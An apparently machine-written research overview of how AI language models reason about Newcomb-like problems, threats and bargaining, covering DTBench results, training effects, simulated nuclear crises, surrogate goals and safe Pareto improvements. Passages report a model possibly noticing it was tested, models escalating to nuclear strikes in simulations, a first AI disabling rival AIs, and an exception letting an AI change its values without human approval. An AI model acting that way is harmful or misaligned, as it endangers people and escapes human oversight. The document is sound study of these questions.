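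The main test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems that grew out of a 2024 study by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), 407 of the questions test whether a model can reason correctly, for example by working out what CDT recommends. Another 130 test its attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two. Random guessing scores 40% on the first set, according to the research group Epoch AI, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98%.

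The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better were also more likely to favor EDT over CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in recent Claude models. Agreement with EDT also rises when a model spends more computation on its answer. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems and found 84% support for EDT. However, the models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some of them may have rejected causal reasoning because they couldn't follow it. That explanation can't apply to a model that answers 98% of such questions correctly.

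The more capable models may actually be following FDT, which agrees with EDT on most DTBench questions. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. One of these problems was a version of XOR Blackmail, where it refused to pay even though EDT recommends paying. Anthropic adds that noticing this was a test may have influenced the model. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 trials.

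We can still infer little from this about how models respond to threats. Evidential and causal reasoners both pay in Mechanical Blackmail, so a model that sides with EDT in Newcomb's problem might well pay a blackmailer. The important question for threats is whether the model is updateless, and only a few DTBench questions test this, including one like the story of the traveller in the desert. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, the DTBench team said they tentatively planned to add more such questions and measure updatelessness separately.

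It is also unclear how firmly models hold these views. In an informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, seven models all took one box. When the tester replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, the DeepSeek and Kimi models switched to taking both. An evidential reasoner would switch too, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is now worth about $991 on average and both are worth about $1,010. The switch therefore doesn't show that the models had become causal reasoners. Grok calculated nearly the same figures and still took one box, against its own arithmetic. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, from 2025, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, and that asking what it "would" do instead of "should" do might change the answer.

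### Does training by reward favour causal choice?

Reinforcement learning could push models towards CDT even if they now lean away from it. In value-based methods, a system estimates how much reward each action brings and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In 2021 Bell and colleagues studied such systems in environments where the rewards can depend on the system's own policy, as in Newcomb's problem. According to a summary in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they showed that these systems may miss the best policy and can settle only on a ratifiable one, meaning a policy the system would have no reason to change once the environment has responded to it.

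Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows only the probability $q$ that the system will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The average rewards are then

$$Q(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,q \qquad Q(\text{both boxes})=1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes brings the system $1,000 more whatever $q$ is, so it learns to take both. As it does so, $q$ falls towards zero and the system's reward falls towards $1,000. Always taking one box would earn $1,000,000, but the system can't settle on that policy because it estimates a higher reward for taking both. If the predictor could foresee each random choice and not just its probability, the box would be full exactly when the system took one box, and the system would learn to take one box.

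The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose a system loses 10 by paying and 50 by refusing, and threateners target it more often the more often it pays. It learns only from what happens after a threat arrives, and at that point paying always loses less, so it learns to pay and receives more threats. A system that already refused would get few threats to learn from, but if some threateners misjudged it and it sometimes tried paying, it would gradually learn to pay.

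Developers usually train language models by a more direct method, which makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average. The Kimi experiment shows how this can also favour CDT. In its prisoner's dilemmas, two copies of the model each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time and scored each one against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate and eight betray, the cooperators score about −0.07 on average and the betrayers about 1.07, so training makes betrayal more likely.

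After 70 training steps, Kimi K2.6 had also changed its answers to abstract questions. On net, about 32% of the DTBench answers that had agreed only with EDT now agreed only with CDT. But the change depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the model answered yes in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose members often favour FDT, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes before or after training.

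The experimenters think developers are very unlikely to train models on games exactly like these. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more realistic settings, and further training might easily reverse it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently prefer FDT, which suggests that ordinary training hasn't yet made leading models endorse CDT.

### What do models accept in an ultimatum game?

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the smallest share they would accept of sums from $10 to $10,000. They also asked what share the models would offer as proposers.

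| Model | Average smallest acceptable share | Average share offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral (7B) | 46.7% | 62.3% |

Only GPT-5 mini comes close to a causal reasoner who cares only about money. Several other models require at least as large a share as people do. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that DeepSeek and Gemma required more than 20% of $10 but less than 4% of $10,000. Indian villagers were similarly more willing to accept low offers when the stakes were high. The larger Llama model, acting for itself against another AI, instead required about 2% of $10 and more than half of $10,000.

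The answers also depended on who was playing. The smaller Llama model insisted on at least half except when acting for itself against another AI, when it would accept very little. But Araujo and Uhlig also changed the wording, asking what share "I should accept" when the responder was a person and what share "you would accept" when it was the model. The comparison mixes the model's advice with a prediction about its own conduct. The larger Llama model's offers varied too. It offered another AI about 92% of $10 when acting for itself, but only about 20% when advising a person. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite produced the very generous offers.

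The models in this study were not given actual offers. The AI sellers that Yao and colleagues tested were, and all of them accepted, even when the offer was very low. A causal reasoner who wanted only money would also accept, but so would an evidential reasoner, or an FDT agent who thought the buyer had chosen the offer without predicting the response.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering models towards sadness or disgust made most of them reject more offers in the ultimatum game, as it does with people. The paper suggests the models may have learned this from descriptions of human experiments in their training data. If so, a model that turns down a low offer may be reproducing what people do, without having any view about fairness or any policy of resisting exploitation.

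### What do models do in a simulated nuclear crisis?

In the largest of these tests to involve threats, models almost never backed down. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing what the other had chosen. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

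A causal reasoner gives in to a threat only if she believes that refusing will bring on the harm and giving in will prevent it, so this behavior need not conflict with the weakness that critics find in CDT. In Payne's game, announcements were not binding. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. Claude's announcements were mostly accurate at low stakes, but once a crisis had turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. A rival therefore had no visible commitment to give in to, and little assurance that a concession would end the danger.

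The models also had reason to hold out to protect their reputations. Some games allowed up to 40 turns, and in some scenarios a country that backed down risked losing its allies. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation, or that training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to give in.

The models behaved very differently under deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one deadline game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear strike on the last turn, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. A random accident in the simulation then turned the strike into all-out war. This fits the chain store paradox, since a reputation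 for restraint has no use after the final round. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

### How could a test identify a causal reasoner?

The tests differ in how closely they resemble a committed threat or a final offer:

| Test | Is the other side committed? | Can the model see this before it chooses? | What is at stake? |
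|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench | In some of the stories | Yes, as part of the story | Nothing |
| Araujo and Uhlig | Yes, under the rules of the game | It knows the rules but sees no offer | Imaginary money |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes, to a final offer | Yes | Profit within the game |
| Payne | No | It sees only announcements that bind nobody | Victory in the simulation |

A model could give in to a threat because it reasons causally, because its training rewarded politeness, because it was instructed to avoid harm, or because people in similar stories usually give in. It could refuse because it is updateless, or because it has learned that refusing blackmail is the proper thing to write. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) found in early trials that some models never gave in while others often yielded even to pointless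 threats, and CDT recommends neither habit. They had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied behaviour.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare the same model's choices in several situations. Suppose that the threatened harm is much worse than the payment, that the model knows all the facts, and that nobody will threaten it again. The possible explanations then lead to different choices:

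| Kind of agent | Empty threat | Committed threat from someone who predicted payment | Committed threat from someone who made no prediction | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential reasoner | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| FDT agent | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Agent that gives in out of politeness | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
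| Agent with a habit of refusing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The strongest evidence that a model follows causal decision theory would be that it refuses empty threats, pays committed ones regardless of how the commitment came about, and refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail. The experimenter would need to use unfamiliar stories, because models have read about the standard cases and may repeat the answers. The pattern would also have to hold when the wording and instructions change, and when the model is spending a budget it needs for another task, not just when it is asked what is rational.

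Another check would be to offer the model a chance to commit in advance. A causal reasoner would pay to bind itself to refuse if the threatener had not yet examined it, but not if the threatener had already decided by examining an old copy of it, as in Retro Blackmail. A model that gives in out of politeness has no such reason to treat the two cases differently.

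## How much could this weakness cost powerful AI systems, and what can be done?

Causal reasoning alone would not cost a powerful AI system much. For rivals to take a lot from it by committing first, five other conditions would have to hold together:

- Several systems have comparable power.
- Rivals can find out that the AI gives way to commitments.
- Rivals can bind themselves and prove that they have.
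- The AI expects too little benefit from a reputation for refusing.
- The AI has had no chance to commit before its rivals.

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first condition. They assume that the first powerful AI will try to disable all the others, and that a second one survives only if it finishes its defences before the attack comes. The first AI therefore ends up alone if

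$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, the first AI almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance is only about 0.3%. An AI that has disabled all its rivals has nobody left to exploit it, so the weakness matters mainly in a multipolar setting, a world with several powerful agents, none of which can dictate to the rest.

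The other conditions affect one another. If AI systems can read each other's code, an AI's rivals can learn how it decides and prove their commitments to it. But the AI can also prove a commitment to them, so a lot depends on whether it does so in time.

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to commit easily and credibly. He also expects reputation to restrain them less than it restrains people, for two reasons. The threatened harm may be so great that no later benefit could make up for it, and an AI may not believe that other powerful agents are waiting to bully it if it shows weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, especially where no authority keeps order, and that we should want AI systems to be less prone to this than we are.

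DiGiovanni doubts that causal reasoners in particular would fall behind. Supporters of rival theories often say that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people give away how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold in an interview already looks confident when she walks in. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* replies that resolving beforehand to be bold causes her to look confident, so a causal reasoner has reason to do it. An AI could resist exploitation by committing in the same way, but only if its rivals haven't already bound themselves.

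### Is it better for an AI to yield?

Suppose an AI acting for a group of people is dividing resources worth 100 with a rival AI. The payoffs are invented to illustrate different ways the division can go wrong.

| What happens | The AI's side | The rival's side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split the resources equally | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The AI gives way to a demand for 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The AI refuses and the rival carries out a threat | −200 | 30 | −170 |
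| Both refuse to give way and they go to war | −300 | −300 | −600 |

Suppose the AI's side gets 50 if it refuses and the rival backs down, but −200 if it refuses and the rival carries out its threat. Giving way leaves it with 20 and the other 30 goes to the rival, so nothing is destroyed. Refusing is better on average only if the chance that the rival will act is below 12%. If the threatened loss were 2,000, the chance would have to be below about 1.5%.

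An AI that yields may therefore be safer for people than one that never does. Kokotajlo fears that an AI with good values could fight so much with systems that have other values that we would wish we had built a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Threats are aimed at what the target values, so nobody would hurt people to extort something from an AI that didn't care about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who on balance think several powerful AIs would be safer for humanity than one, also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs kept fighting.

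Another reason to want an AI that yields is that people may need to deter it if its goals turn out to be bad, perhaps by threatening to shut it down. A causal reasoner that believed the threat would respond to it, while an AI built never to give in might fight.

But an AI that always yields may lose repeatedly. If a rival takes 80% of what the AI has left each time, two demands reduce its resources from 100 units to 4. A rival could also demand control of the systems that keep people safe, and yielding to that demand could be as bad as losing a war. The case for yielding is strongest when the demands are limited and the rival would do something tolerable with what it gets.

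### Rules that developers could adopt

A rule of never giving in deters rivals who take it into account. But it leads to disaster when a rival has already committed itself, or when two developers adopt the rule but disagree about what counts as a threat.

Graded refusal can deter a rival with much less risk than always refusing. Suppose that refusing the demand for 80 would lead to war. The rival gets 80 if the AI accepts, −300 if it refuses, and 50 from an equal split. The AI then only has to refuse about 8% of the time to make the demand worse for the rival than an equal split. If the rival makes the demand anyway, the AI's side gets about −6 on average, compared with 20 from accepting and −300 from always refusing. But an 8% chance of war may still be far too high, and the AI has to know how bad war would be for the rival to calculate how often to refuse.

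Developers could try to keep the AI's disposition private. This is hard for a company that sells access to its AI, because a rival can test a threat on the public version as often as it likes. Secrecy also stops the AI from proving anything about itself that would deter threats or make them less harmful.

An AI could also delay commitments until it knows more. DiGiovanni (2026), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that AIs can lock in incompatible demands because verifying what the other side has done takes time. Waiting reduces this danger, but gives a bolder rival time to commit first. An AI might instead make a commitment that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni thinks AIs might reject this too, since a rival that knew about the condition could exploit it by demanding more.

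### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat less harmful if the rival carries it out, which none of these rules does. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain it with a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions:

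1. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market. She could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless his agent agrees.
2. Before she does, Bob gives his agent an extra goal. It now cares as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing her from spending it on the advertisements.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100. This would cost her the same, and the agent is just as likely to give in.
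4. If the agent refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose the agent gives in 70% of the time, and Bob loses 10 when it gives in and 100 when Alice runs the advertisements. His average loss from an ordinary threat is $0.7\times10+0.3\times100=37$. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, his average loss is 7 and she is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the change. She would have a reason to resist if Bob made his agent refuse every threat. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her bargaining position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

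Bob's surrogate goal helps him only when his agent refuses a threat. A causal reasoner that always gives in would hand over just as much with a surrogate goal as without one, so the surrogate goal does not fix the weakness. It helps an agent that sometimes refuses, whether because it doubts the threat, wants to protect its reputation or follows a policy of graded refusal.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the burning money, and she needs some reason to prefer the new threat, because if both work equally well, she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent a little less likely to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if Alice hadn't noticed the surrogate goal. Or he could make the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, so that Alice could get the same result with a threat that takes slightly fewer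 resources.

### Can language models adopt one?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in a study published in April 2026. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money. They aimed to make a model as likely to give in to the money-burning threat as it had originally been to give in to the ordinary one.

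They compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which is further training, on examples of the desired responses. The third was scaffolding, a program that calls the model several times. One call checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, another call rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and a final call produces the decision. The final call doesn't include the original threat, so the model can't base its decision on the fact that burning money would do no real harm.

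The researchers measured the error as the average squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. They also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. For example, a model with a surrogate goal should not start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

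| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Approximate change in unrelated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answer only | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1–5 points |

Scaffolding had the fewest side effects overall, because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a threat to burn money. It also had almost no effect on scores in general tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores. Scaffolding worked badly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable results for only 55 of the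 101 scenarios.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Current models might follow the simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may no longer hold. The experiment also tested only the targets of threats, not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

People in real disputes also have more choices than giving in or refusing. A business owner might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A threat might also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

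### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off no matter how they would have bargained without it. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, or even on what would otherwise have happened. This helps in the game of chicken, where each driver may expect the other to swerve and so see no benefit in agreeing to toss a coin.

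Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of chicken where the second player has an extra option. She can concede, which gives the first player 8 and her nothing, whatever he does. She would never choose this on her own, because swerving always gives her more. But conceding produces a total of 8 for them to share, and every other outcome produces at most 6.

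The players agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they have bound themselves to act on the result as follows:

| What they write (first player, second player) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and otherwise both swerving |
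| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | She concedes and he pays her 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | She concedes and he pays her 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | She concedes and he pays her 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This changes the scale but not the incentives. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, for example, each still dares one time in six. They should therefore play the token game just as they would have played the original, and neither can end up worse off. The token game keeps some chance of a crash because removing it, with nothing else changed, would make daring safer, and both players would dare more often.

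Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to avoid the crash in ordinary chicken, where the players get 6 between them unless they crash and lose 18. The players always choose an outcome worth 6, but if both wrote "dare", they pay 24 to an outside investor, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. The investor buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players keep the purchase price. If each player dares one time in six, the right is worth $24/36$, or about 0.67. The scheme assumes that the players can always afford such payments, which seems unlikely if the alternative is a war that could destroy them.

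To see how often improvements of this kind exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Improvements existed in many more games when payments were allowed. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since they could now argue about who should pay whom.

Another method is renegotiation. In an example from DiGiovanni, one AI demands that a successor system give its values a 50% share, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that if bargaining fails, each will try to seize control without using the device, which would make their conflict less destructive. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs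 that can read each other and renegotiate in this way. They find that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. The players can also ensure that nobody ends up worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands.

### Why might agents refuse an improvement?

An agent may worry that its rivals will demand more once failure is less harmful, much as people may take more risks once they have insurance. DiGiovanni suggests two conditions that might reassure it. The first is that a rival demands the same as it would if the agent refused to take part. The second, which is stricter, is that the rival demands the same as it would if it had known from the beginning that the agent would refuse. A demand can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a rival might demand 60% whether or not the agent takes part, because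 it expected the agent to take part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the agent would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

Agents also need to verify what a rival would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which was the difficulty with Friendly and Clippy. A surrogate goal might avoid this problem. If developers give an AI such a goal and then let it do all the bargaining, rivals may only need to check that its goals have changed.

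The results on renegotiation also assume that agents commit independently of one another. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but still wants to check the case where one agent can announce its commitment first, which is when a causal reasoner is most vulnerable.

### Can developers leave the problem to later systems?

More capable AIs may be better at bargaining than the people who build them, and DiGiovanni expects them to use safe Pareto improvements by default. But people or earlier AIs might rule out these methods by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people.

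The order in which an AI adopts a surrogate goal and decides what to demand may also matter. If it adopts the goal first, then when it decides on its demands, it cares about the threats it will face. If it decides on its demands first, it has a reason to demand too much, because it knows the surrogate goal will later make those threats harmless to it. Developers who leave surrogate goals to later systems may therefore also need to leave other bargaining commitments to those systems.

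In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it has begun testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It is also building a benchmark for how well models understand these improvements. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them, even when given a lot of background. The Center says that having very few people working on the problem is holding back progress.
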